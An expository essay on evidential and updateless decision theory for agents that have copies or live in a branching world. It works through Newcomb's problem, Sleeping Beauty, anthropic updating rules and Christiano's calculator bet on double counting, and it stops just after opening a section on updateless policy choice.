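# Evidential and updateless decision theory when an agent has copies or the world branches

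## What the two theories compute, and what copies and branches add

Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by a probability, and adds up the results. An agent that follows EDT chooses among actions using the probabilities it holds after everything it has observed, while one that follows UDT chooses among policies using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation the agent might make.

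EDT and UDT recommend the same action in most everyday choices. Someone who plans on Sunday to take an umbrella if Monday's sky is grey will still want to take it when she sees a grey sky. The theories are much more likely to disagree when an agent may have copies, meaning other instances of it, at another place or time, whose choices match its own. A person who faces the same choice twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, has a copy. So does a program that runs on two machines. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, and very many of them contain a version of each of us. For such agents, an observation can carry information about which copy one is, and a single decision settles what several copies do. EDT and UDT treat both facts differently, so they can recommend different actions.

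### Two expected utilities

Under EDT, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given that the agent takes the action. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies this to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing without having had any fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, and failing with fun −2. Studying gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The whole result depends on letting the chance of passing vary with the action. With one fixed chance for both options, having fun would win every time.

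Studying helps cause the pass, but the formula works the same way when an action is only a sign of something and doesn't cause it. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, isolates that case. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it had forecast one-boxing.

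Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the million is there if it one-boxes, and 5% confident if it two-boxes, and that utility is proportional to money. Then:

- one-boxing: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- two-boxing: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1000 = 51,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the expected payoff is 750,000 for one-boxing and 251,000 for two-boxing (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*).

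Under causal decision theory (CDT), the rival to EDT, an agent should take the action with the best expected effects, ignoring correlations that are not causal. A CDT agent two-boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and taking both boxes brings $1000 more either way. Causal theorists object that EDT confuses good news with good outcomes, because one-boxing is a sign that the million is there but does not put it there. Evidential theorists point out that nearly all previous players left with a million if they one-boxed and a thousand if they two-boxed. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

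UDT was developed in online discussion, not in journals. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, a program that receives an input (all of its memories and sensory data) and returns an output. The same algorithm may be running in several places, and it returns the same output wherever it receives the same input. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Dai's agent considers all the worlds it cares about, finds each place where its algorithm receives the input, and picks the output that makes those worlds go best overall. It never explicitly updates its probabilities. A world where the input never occurs, and where nothing else depends on the output, adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

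Dai's first version chose an output for the one input at hand. A later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and that is the version meant by UDT from here on. In the notation used above, the expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

where h ranges over complete histories of the world and P is the prior, the agent's probabilities before any observation. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, once. When it later observes x, it looks up what that policy assigns to x and does it. The observation selects a line in the plan and leaves the plan as it was.

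A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected utility under the prior. Cooper and colleagues describe this as the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. For a causal theorist, which policy that is depends on the time chosen. If the predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist would see no point in committing to one-boxing at any time after birth. Cooper and colleagues therefore use an evidential notion of ex ante optimality, which counts everything correlated with a policy, whether or not the policy causes it. The formula for EU(π) does the same, because it conditions on the policy.

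In the standard Newcomb's problem the agent can observe only one thing, two boxes of which one is closed, so a policy amounts to an action and UDT gives the same 950,000 and 51,000 as EDT. Suppose instead that the closed box is made of glass, and the predictor forecasts what the agent will do after seeing the contents. An EDT agent who sees the million compares 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If it sees an empty box, it compares 0 with 1000 and again takes both. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so before looking, the agent should expect only about 51,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the thousand whatever it sees can expect about 950,000, so a UDT agent leaves the thousand even when it sees the million. An exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out an awkward consequence for EDT, that an agent following it would pay something like $500 not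 to see what is in the box.

The glass box case doesn't appear to involve copies. It shows only that using the prior differs from using what the agent has learned since. To see what copies add, we need to consider an unusual kind of learning.

### Knowing where you are

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he now came to believe that he himself was making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this sort of ignorance to having an accurate map of the world without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

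Self-locating information is information about which observer one is, or which time or branch one is in, as opposed to what the whole world is like. David Lewis described a case where only this information is missing. Two gods inhabit one world, and each knows every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. It seems possible that neither knows which of the two he is.

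To represent this, philosophers replace possible worlds with centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time. Lewis's two gods are certain which possible world they are in, but divide their probability between two centered worlds within it. Lewis thought decision theory would barely need to change, because probabilities and utilities can be assigned to centered worlds just as well as to possible worlds. He was more or less right about choices made at a single moment, but problems arise when the agent learns.

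The standard rule for learning is conditionalization, which rules out the possibilities that the new evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Under this rule, a person who is certain of something stays certain of it forever. But someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should give up that certainty by noon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that conditionalization needs to be amended or supplemented for self-locating beliefs like this one. They still disagree about how to do it.

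### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, made this an active dispute. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and between the two awakenings they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. The awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows the whole arrangement in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

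Halfers answer one half. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once. She learns nothing on waking that she didn't already expect, so she has no reason to change her credence.

Thirders answer one third. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads. Elga, a thirder, gives an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. On waking, Beauty is in one of three predicaments: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally probable, since they feel the same and belong to the same world. The two tails predicaments must therefore be equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads one half. The researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so they could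 just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first awakening, and Beauty would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. "Heads and Monday" is therefore exactly as probable as "tails and Monday", so all three predicaments are equally probable and each gets one third.

Oddly, on Sunday Beauty gives heads a probability of one half while being certain that on Monday she will give it one third. She will have learned no new fact about the world by then, and she will have lost no memories, because she takes the drug only after the first awakening. Elga accepts this and explains the change by her location in time. When she wakes, what day it is becomes relevant to the coin in a way it wasn't on Sunday, because if today is Tuesday the coin certainly landed tails. Halfers can fairly reply that this describes the change without showing that it is rationally required. Elga's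 argument also depends heavily on his step about Monday, which some halfers reject.

On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch, and each branch has a weight (its squared amplitude) that plays the role of a probability. If a quantum device with two equally weighted results replaces the coin, heads and tails both occur, so all three awakenings take place. Beauty can know everything about the universe and still not know which awakening this one is, so all her uncertainty is now of the kind Lewis's gods had.

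### Three rules for updating

Thirding and halfing are verdicts on a single case. Behind them stand general rules for updating on evidence of the form "I observe x". Each rule starts from a prior over plain worlds, without arrows, and multiplies the prior probability of each world w by a likelihood L(w):

P(w | x) = P(w) · L(w) / Σ P(v) · L(v)

where the sum runs over all the worlds v that the agent considers possible. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w who observe x, and N(w) the number of all observers in w. "Observer" here means an observer at a moment, so that Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday count as two. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three rules:

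- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) sets L(w) proportional to n(w). It favours a world in proportion to how many observers in it have one's evidence.
- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) favours a world in proportion to the share of its observers, within a chosen reference class, who have one's evidence. With the widest class, which takes in every observer, L(w) = n(w) / N(w).
- Minimal-reference-class SSA shrinks the class to those who have exactly one's evidence. The share is then always 1 if there is anybody in the class at all, so L(w) = 1 if n(w) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule only excludes worlds in which nobody has one's evidence.

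After any of these updates the agent usually splits each world's probability evenly among the observers in it who have the evidence.

Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so n is 1 or 2 respectively. SIA multiplies the even prior by these numbers, which gives heads a probability of one third after normalizing, the thirder answer. SSA with the minimal reference class assigns a likelihood of 1 to both outcomes, so heads stays at one half, the halfer answer. SSA with the widest class gives the same result if her awakenings are the only observers that count, because the likelihoods are then 1/1 and 2/2.

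That condition about which observers count strongly affects the answer. If each world contains one more observer-moment, such as Beauty herself on Sunday evening, the widest-class likelihoods become 1/2 and 2/3, and the probability of heads is 3/7. With a hundred extra observers in each world, it falls to about 0.336. Widest-class SSA is therefore close to thirding in a well-populated world, and the familiar claim that SSA yields halfing holds only when there are no observer-moments besides the awakenings.

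The two reference classes give different probabilities in a case about jackets, which the same essay turns into a bet. You close your eyes and enter a room with nine other people. God picks one of the ten at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. You open your eyes and see that your jacket is red. One observer in ten sees this on heads and all ten do on tails, so the widest-class likelihoods are 1/10 and 1, and the probability of heads falls to 1/11. SIA, with counts of 1 and 10, also gives 1/11. Minimal-class SSA stays at one half, because someone would see that their jacket is red either way.

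The rules also give different probabilities in Beauty's own case if the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Her evidence then fits one awakening if the coin landed heads and one if it landed tails. The table gives the probability of heads in each situation, again counting only the people and awakenings in the story.

| Situation | SIA | Widest-class SSA | Minimal-class SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
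| Beauty wakes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beauty learns that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| You see that your jacket is red | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/2 |

The middle row shows that halfers can hold different views. Under widest-class SSA, Beauty gives heads a probability of two thirds once she learns it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Under minimal-class SSA she stays at one half, which sounds more sensible, but she gets there by applying the rule afresh to her new evidence. If she had only ruled out Tuesday and rescaled her remaining probabilities, she would have reached two thirds.

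*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* derives each of these rules from a different pair of answers to two questions. The first is how likely I was to exist at all if w is the true world. The second is how likely I was, given that I exist in w, to be this observer and not another. If I was bound to exist and bound to be the very person I am, the result is minimal-class SSA. If I was bound to exist but could equally have been any of the N(w) observers, the likelihood is n(w) / N(w), which is the widest-class rule. If my chance of existing is also proportional to N(w), the likelihood becomes N(w) × n(w) / N(w) = n(w), which is SIA. The essay argues that, in this setup, the widest-class answer is somewhat more compelling than SIA, and it expresses some sympathy for the minimal-class one.

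Each rule faces objections. If one cosmological theory implies a trillion times as many observers with our evidence as its rival does, SIA favours it by a trillion to one before anyone has run an experiment. This objection is known as the presumptuous philosopher. Widest-class SSA leads to the Doomsday Argument, in which our being among the earlier humans is evidence that there will not be many later ones. Nobody has a principled way to decide who belongs in its class, for example whether chimpanzees do. Minimal-class SSA gives no weight to the red jacket, and in a universe so large that someone makes every possible observation, an agent using it could learn almost nothing from any observation. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, concludes that rationality never requires any particular assignment of purely self-locating probabilities. Other critics reject particular rules because they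 allow Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are acceptable separately but together lose money whatever happens.

EDT does not specify which of these rules to use. An EDT agent acts on updated probabilities, so different rules can lead to different actions. An updateless agent doesn't need any of these rules when it chooses, because the sum it maximises contains only prior probabilities.

### Where copies enter a choice

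With a rule for updating in hand, one can write out the evidential calculation for an agent that has observed x and is considering action a:

EU(a | x) = Σ P(w | x, a) · U(w, a)

Here w ranges over worlds, and U(w, a) is the expected utility in w if the agent takes action a, including the effects of what its copies in w then do. Copies can affect the result through the update on the evidence, the number of copies who act alike, and what the action reveals.

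A version of Newcomb's problem shows the effect of updating on the evidence, which means moving from the prior P(w) to P(w | x). Cooper and colleagues model the 75% predictor as someone who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random. On tails, the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, so it is in Sleeping Beauty's position, with one instance on heads and two on tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/2 to tails and 1/4 to being the simulation, while a thirder assigns 2/3 and 1/3. If utility depends only on the money the real agent receives, the evidential formula gives one-boxing a value of 750,000 for the halfer, the same value as under the prior, and about 833,000 for the thirder. Both still one-box, but with stakes closer together they could choose differently.

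The number of copies who act alike affects U(w, a). If Beauty is offered a ticket at every awakening that pays $1 on tails, she will accept every time or not at all, so accepting is worth $2 in the tails world. UDT also counts both payouts, because it evaluates the whole policy of accepting, but it doesn't first shift probability towards tails. An evidential thirder combines that shift with the doubled payout, which critics call double counting.

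The copies that matter for the update can differ from the copies that matter for the action. Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, who have all the same observations as the agent, from copies that only act as it does. A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a copy of the second kind. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two prisoners each confess or keep silent. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both keep silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. If you are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do, silence has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4 and confessing has 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, so an EDT agent keeps silent. You know which prisoner you are, so there is no self-locating update to make. The red jackets may be the opposite case. On tails, ten people have the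 same evidence, but unconscious differences might lead some of them to decide differently.

Learning that it takes action a changes the agent's beliefs from P(w | x) to P(w | x, a), and this change is what the action reveals. In the classic example, which involves no copies, smoking is harmless but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so the probability of cancer is 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.2 for those who don't. If cancer has utility −10 and the pleasure of smoking has utility 1, the expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Defenders of EDT answer that someone who feels the desire already has the bad news, and that acting on the desire adds no further evidence. When there are copies, an action can also be evidence about the agent's location. If agents like you are more likely to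 press a certain button in one world than in another, or on one day than on another, then finding that you press it is evidence about which world or day you are in.

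## How an evidential agent counts its copies

An evidential agent with copies multiplies the payoff of an action by the number of copies who take it. If it updated by SIA or widest-class SSA, it may have already counted those copies when it set its probabilities. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a bet in which an agent that counts them both times accepts terms almost anyone would call reckless.

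### The calculator bet

Someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement X. You win $1 if X is true and lose $L if it is false. You can't check X in your head, and you think it is as likely to be true as false. You have a calculator that is right 99% of the time and wrong, at random, the other 1%. It displays "true". How large can L get before you should refuse the bet?

For someone without copies, this is easy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of X after the calculator's verdict is

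P(X | "true") = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The bet is worth taking if 0.99 × 1 is greater than 0.01 × L, so you should accept any L below 99, or odds of up to 99 to 1.

Now suppose that N copies of you face this same decision, each with its own calculator. They could live on distant planets in a very large universe, or in other branches of a quantum world. X is a mathematical statement, so it has the same truth value for all of them. If X is true, about 0.99N copies read "true" on their calculators. If it is false, about 0.01N do. The copies who read "true" are in exactly your position and will choose as you do. Suppose also that you care about a dollar any of them wins as much as a dollar of your own.

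An evidential agent in this position first updates and becomes 99% confident of X. SIA and widest-class SSA agree on this, because the number of copies who read "true" and their share of all the copies are both 99 times as large if X is true. The agent then adds up what all the copies who read "true" will win or lose if it accepts:

EU(accept) = 0.99 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × L = N × (0.9801 − 0.0001 × L)

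Refusing is worth 0, so the agent accepts whenever L is below 0.9801 / 0.0001 = 9,801. It bets at odds of up to 9,801 to 1, as if it were 99.99% confident in the calculator's verdict, although the calculator is wrong 1% of the time.

Christiano's own example has a loss of $1000. The agent values that bet at about +$0.88 for each of the N copies and takes it without hesitation. Before any calculator had displayed anything, the value of a policy of accepting on "true" was

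0.5 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1000 = −4.505N

which is an average loss of about $4.50 per copy. With L left open, the same sum is positive only when L is below 99, the limit for a person with no copies.

In general, suppose the prior odds on X are q to 1, and the calculator is right k times as often as it is wrong. The policy that is best in advance risks up to $qk to win $1 on X, while the evidential agent risks up to $qk². The evidential agent double counts the evidence, using it twice and the prior once. If X had started at only 1%, the calculator's verdict would raise it to 50%, and the evidential agent would then risk up to $99 to win $1 on X, despite considering it only 50% likely.

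### What the result depends on

Christiano's argument works only if the world is large, the agent cares equally about all its copies, the copies' choices match the agent's, and the agent updates before it adds up the payoffs.

The size of the world matters because an agent without copies counts only itself. If there are N copies, including the agent, and the agent reads "true", then the expected number who read "true" is 1 + 0.99(N − 1) if X is true and 1 + 0.01(N − 1) if X is false. The largest acceptable loss is 99 times the first number divided by the second.

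| Copies, including the agent | Largest loss accepted for a chance to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $99 |
| 2 | $195 |
| 10 | $900 |
| 100 | $4,926 |
| 1,000 | $8,918 |
| 1,000,000 | $9,800 |

A second copy alone nearly doubles the limit, so the problem doesn't need a vast universe, although it is worse in one. The problem does require the calculators to fail independently. If all the copies looked X up in the same table, and the table had a 1% chance of a misprint, then either everyone would read "true" or nobody would. If they read "true", all N copies would bet whether X was true or false, so N would cancel out and the limit would be 99 again.

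The argument doesn't require the agent to care equally about every copy. An agent that cares only about its own winnings compares 0.99 × 1 with 0.01 × L and will risk up to $99. If it also gives each copy's dollar a thousandth of the weight of its own, and there are a million copies, it will risk up to about $8,920, because there are so many copies that their combined winnings and losses outweigh its own. Caring about average winnings instead of the total brings the limit back to $99 if the agent averages over the copies who bet, but not if it averages over all N copies. In that case the limit is $9,801, since N is the same whether X is true or false.

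If the copies choose independently of the agent, their winnings are the same whether it accepts or refuses, so those winnings don't affect the comparison and the limit is 99, however much the agent cares about the copies. Weak correlation has the same effect as weak concern. A copy whose probability of accepting is one in a thousand higher if the agent accepts counts a thousandth as much as a copy that matches perfectly.

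The double counting can also disappear if more copies match the agent's choice than Christiano assumed. Suppose each copy who reads "false" can make the mirror-image bet, winning $1 if X is false and losing $L if it is true, and that these copies also accept if the agent accepts. Then 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $L whether or not X is true, so the agent's confidence in X no longer matters, and it accepts only when L is below 99. These copies affect the result when they have bets of their own, though Christiano left them out as irrelevant to it. The double counting returns if the bookmaker picks one verdict at random and offers bets only to the copies who read that verdict. The others then have nothing to accept, and the limit on L goes back to 9,801.

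Someone made a broader version of this point in a discussion on *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*. An agent's choice is correlated with the choices of similar beings throughout the universe who are betting on many different questions, and if the agent takes all of them into account, it should bet at the ordinary odds. Finnveden thought this might be right but found it unsatisfying, because it works only when a bet is small compared with everything else the agent's choice is correlated with, as most bets are. If the stakes of one decision were high enough throughout the universe, the agent might still make an exception and double count.

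The remaining assumption is that the agent updates first. Under minimal-class SSA the agent stays at 50%, since in a large world someone reads "true" whether or not X is true, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × L. It accepts odds of up to 99 to 1 because 99 times as many copies make the bet if X is true as if X is false. It seems strange to bet so heavily on a reliable calculator's verdict while remaining at 50%, but the difference in the number of copies justifies the bet. This also works in small worlds, where the rule excludes possibilities in which nobody reads "true", because nobody would have bet in those cases anyway. The essay *Anthropics* ranks minimal-class SSA above the other traditional rules partly because it leads to ex ante optimal decisions when combined with an evidential-like decision theory. SIA needs a causal-like theory to do the same.

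Refusing to update has its own risks, however, because it relies on the copies to supply the missing weight. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* shows this with a bet on the red jackets, which go to one person in ten on heads and to all ten on tails. Everyone who sees a red jacket can accept a bet that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. Beforehand, each person has a probability of 1/2 × 1/10 of winning and 1/2 of losing, so a policy of accepting is good only if C is above 9. Now take an agent that uses minimal-class SSA and counts only its own payoff, either because it is selfish or because the other nine might decide differently. It calculates 1/2 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 1 and accepts if C is anything above zero. At C = 1 it expects to gain 50 cents from a bet that, beforehand, was worth −40 cents. Working the case through for both rules gives these limits:

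| | Agent counts only its own payoff | Agent counts the payoffs of everyone in a red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-class SSA | accepts if C > 0 | accepts if C > 9 |
| SIA | accepts if C > 9 | accepts if C > 99 |

An agent gets the right limit if it counts the ten people once, in either the probabilities or the payoffs. This makes it hard to use bets to argue against updating in general. An agent that doesn't care about its copies, or isn't correlated with them, gets sensible odds by updating.

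### Betting on heads at one in five

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same pattern in Sleeping Beauty. Suppose Beauty can accept a bet at each awakening that pays $20 if the coin landed heads and costs $10 if it landed tails. She cares about her total winnings from the experiment, and she knows that if the coin landed tails she will choose the same way on both days.

An evidential thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3. She would lose $10 twice on tails, so the bet is worth 1/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 2 × 10, or about −$6.67, and she refuses. To break even she needs $40 on heads, since 1/3 × 40 = 2/3 × 20. Someone with no copies who needed at least $40 on heads to risk losing $10 on tails would be giving heads a probability of 1/5, since 1/5 × 40 = 4/5 × 10.

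An evidential halfer breaks even when the prize is $20, since 1/2 × 20 = 1/2 × 2 × 10. An ordinary bettor who thinks heads has a probability of 1/3 would break even at the same odds. So would Beauty on Sunday, when a plan to accept at every awakening is worth 1/2 × W − 1/2 × 20 for a prize of $W. If the prize were $30, the plan would be worth $5 on Sunday, but the evidential thirder would refuse the bet on waking. She is too cautious here and the agent with the calculator was too bold, but both give too much weight to the world with more copies who bet.

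A causal decision theorist ignores what she does on the other day, which gives four combinations. For a bet that loses $10 on tails, the table shows the prize on heads at which each combination breaks even, and the probability of heads that would lead an ordinary bettor to bet the same way.

| | Counts one awakening (CDT) | Counts both awakenings on tails (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | $10 (1/2) | $20 (1/3) |
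| Thirder | $20 (1/3) | $40 (1/5) |

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the algebra behind the two entries that match. Let Cr(W) be a halfer's credence in world W, N(W) the number of awakenings in it, and X(W) what the bet pays there each time. An evidential halfer accepts if the sum of Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) over all worlds is positive, where N(W) appears because she counts the payoff from every awakening. A causal thirder uses the same sum, but N(W) appears because her credences weight each world by its number of awakenings. An evidential thirder does both, so her sum contains N(W)². This factor is 2² = 4 on tails and 1 on heads, so she bets at odds of four to one against heads.

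Carlsmith warns against inferring beliefs from these bets. The evidential thirder gives heads a probability of one third but demands better terms because more is at stake on tails. He also points out that a halfer who relies on widest-class SSA can end up making the same bets. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on Tuesday after heads as well, but ring a bell when they do. If she hears no bell, her evidence fits one of the two awakenings on heads and both on tails. Widest-class SSA then gives heads a probability of one third, so she bets at one fifth.

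The price Beauty should pay also depends on how she values her copies. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers a coupon that pays £1 on tails and is on sale at every awakening. An evidential thirder who cares about her total gain across awakenings would pay up to 80p for it. Armstrong instead uses the coin's original probabilities, and finds that a Beauty who cares about the total should pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, she should pay only up to 50p, but if her average also includes many other people, the price rises back towards 67p. Selfish copies, who don't care about each other, could pay either price depending on how they define themselves. So whether one third is the right betting probability for heads depends partly on what Beauty wants.

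### Whether the update or the copy count is the mistake

Christiano thinks the agent should keep the sum over copies and drop the update. His reason is easiest to follow in the calculation made from the prior. If u(w) is what each copy who has the agent's evidence wins or loses in world w, and n(w) is the number of such copies, then the expected utility of accepting is

EU = Σ P(w) · n(w) · u(w)

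The product P(w) · n(w), after normalizing, is the probability that SIA assigns to w. In the calculator bet the products are 0.5 × 0.99N and 0.5 × 0.01N, which normalize to 99% and 1%. So the 99% is already in the calculation before any update, as the relative weight of the world where X is true. Christiano concludes that "updating" describes this part of the sum. An agent that updates first and then uses the result as the prior in the formula counts the copies twice, and gets Σ P(w) · n(w)² · u(w).

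Christiano gives up updating rather than the counting of copies, arguing that counting copies is inseparable from EDT. An agent that cares about everyone like it, and whose choice is correlated with theirs, must care twice as much about a world with twice as many of them. The usual arguments for updating either count the observers in different worlds who would have the evidence, or show that people who don't update will accept bad bets. Christiano takes both to be about how to bet, and the sum over copies already gives the right betting odds. If "belief" means the odds at which one would bet, beliefs are outputs of an evidential calculation rather than inputs to it. Other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can still help determine the prior.

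One can just as easily blame the copy count. According to Conitzer, a causal thirder would say that an evidential agent is wrong to count an action's effects once for each copy, that a halfer is wrong not to favour worlds with more awakenings, and that the two mistakes cancel in the usual versions of Sleeping Beauty. This fits the numbers as well as Christiano's account does. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA, so one can't infer an agent's probabilities or decision theory from her decisions. The bets are evidence against combining thirder probabilities with EDT, but rejecting either one in particular requires a further reason. Any other theory on which an agent treats its copies' choices as its own will also count the evidence twice if it starts from updated probabilities.

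One commenter on Christiano's argument denied that there was any mistake and said the agent should accept the bet at 1000 to 1, because its decision also affects how many copies bet along with it. The commenter compared the bet with a version in which every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays. In that version, some copies lose even when X is true. In Christiano's version, copies who read "false" don't bet and so don't lose, which the commenter considered a real improvement.

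The improvement is real, but counting the copies once captures all of it. For example, 100 copies might consider each of 1000 statements, half of them true. Each copy that reads "true" bets, winning $1 if it is right and losing $1000 if it is wrong. Ninety-nine copies read "true" for each true statement, so they win $49,500 across all 500. One copy reads "true" for each false statement, so these copies lose $500,000 across all 500. The copies that read "true" therefore lose $450,500 overall. They won 49,500 of their 50,000 bets, exactly 99%, so they had no further advantage to justify odds beyond 99 to 1.

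A comparison with machine learning, also from the comments, shows where the illusion of an advantage comes from. Suppose programmers train many identical copies of a program by trial and error, rewarding each copy that bets with the total winnings of all the copies. With the same numbers, when X is true, 99 copies each receive a reward of 99, or 9,801 altogether. When X is false, one copy receives −1000. The average reward for accepting is then (9,801 − 1,000) / 100, or about +88, so the program learns to accept. But the copies together win only $99 when X is true and lose $1000 when it is false. The average is positive because each of the 99 winners is credited with the full $99.

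Defenders of updating ask why an agent that has already seen its calculator's verdict should care about an average over other verdicts and other statements. Anyone who does care about that average has to remove one of the two counts.

### Learning by proof

According to Finnveden, an agent makes a similar error if it stops updating on what it observes but still updates on what it proves. Suppose two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, each have an independent 50% probability of being true, and X is the claim that both are true. Of N copies spread across a large universe, half try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Each copy has time for only one statement, and proves it if it is true. If you prove Y1, X then depends only on Y2, so you raise the probability of X from 25% to 50%.

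Someone offers you a bet on X in which you win $1 if X is true and lose $L if it is false, and makes the same offer to everyone who has found a proof. If X is true, all N copies have one. If it is false, Y2 is false, and only the N/2 copies who worked on Y1 do. Assuming that all of them choose as you do, accepting is worth

1/2 × N × 1 − 1/2 × N/2 × L

and you accept any L below 2. From the prior, X has a probability of 1/4, in which case N copies bet and win. There is a probability of 1/2 that exactly one statement is true, in which case N/2 copies bet and lose. The policy is therefore worth N/4 − (N/4) × L, and it is good only if L is below 1. At odds of 2 to 1, which you find just acceptable, the copies lose an average of 25 cents each.

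Unlike the calculator bet, this version requires you to assume that your choice matches those of people who proved a different statement. If you count only the people who proved Y1, there are N/2 of them whether X is true or false, so their number makes no difference and you stop at even odds. Conitzer defends the wider matching for agents whose situations differ only in an irrelevant detail. If we see Kim treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know a reason the side would matter. Similarly, someone who accepts a bet after proving Y1 has good evidence that a similar person would accept it after proving Y2.

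Conitzer also describes a case with nearly the same structure that involves no mathematics. Two Beauties who think alike share a bank account. With probability 1/4 only the first wakes, with probability 1/4 only the second does, and with probability 1/2 both do. Each knows which of the two she is. A Beauty who wakes gives a probability of 2/3 to both being awake, and she counts two bets if both are awake and one if only she is, so she will accept odds of up to 4 to 1 that both are awake. The best policy in advance accepts odds only up to 2 to 1. Replacing Y1 and Y2 with two independent facts about the cosmos, and the proofs with decisive experiments, would also leave the numbers unchanged. The result seems to depend on which agents one's choice matches, and not on whether one learned by proof or by observation.

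Finnveden nevertheless considers the logical case somewhat less bad than the empirical one. Situations like the one with two theorems are rarer than unreliable evidence about a fact, and a more troubling result, in which an agent copies itself after winning a lottery, has no obvious counterpart for proofs. But he calls the failures "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors", and a limited reasoner can't avoid them in the obvious way, by never changing its prior. A person doesn't have a complete and coherent prior. She works out what she believes when a question comes up, and to make those beliefs coherent she has to change them in response to arguments and proofs.

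One reply is that some proofs must be harmless. If you know Y1, your counterpart knows Y2, and your choices still match, then neither of you needed that knowledge to reason as an evidential agent. The beliefs you both needed to start reasoning that way would have to be shared, and shared beliefs cannot produce the double count. Finnveden answers that this reply works only if all correlated agents start from the same core of beliefs. He finds that implausible, since agents could start from different assumptions, and so have different priors about Y1 and Y2, while still choosing alike.

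## How an updateless agent chooses a policy from the prior

An updateless agent can't count its copies twice. It never updates its prior, so each copy enters the expected utility calculation only once, as a place where the agent's choice has effects.

### One procedure in many places

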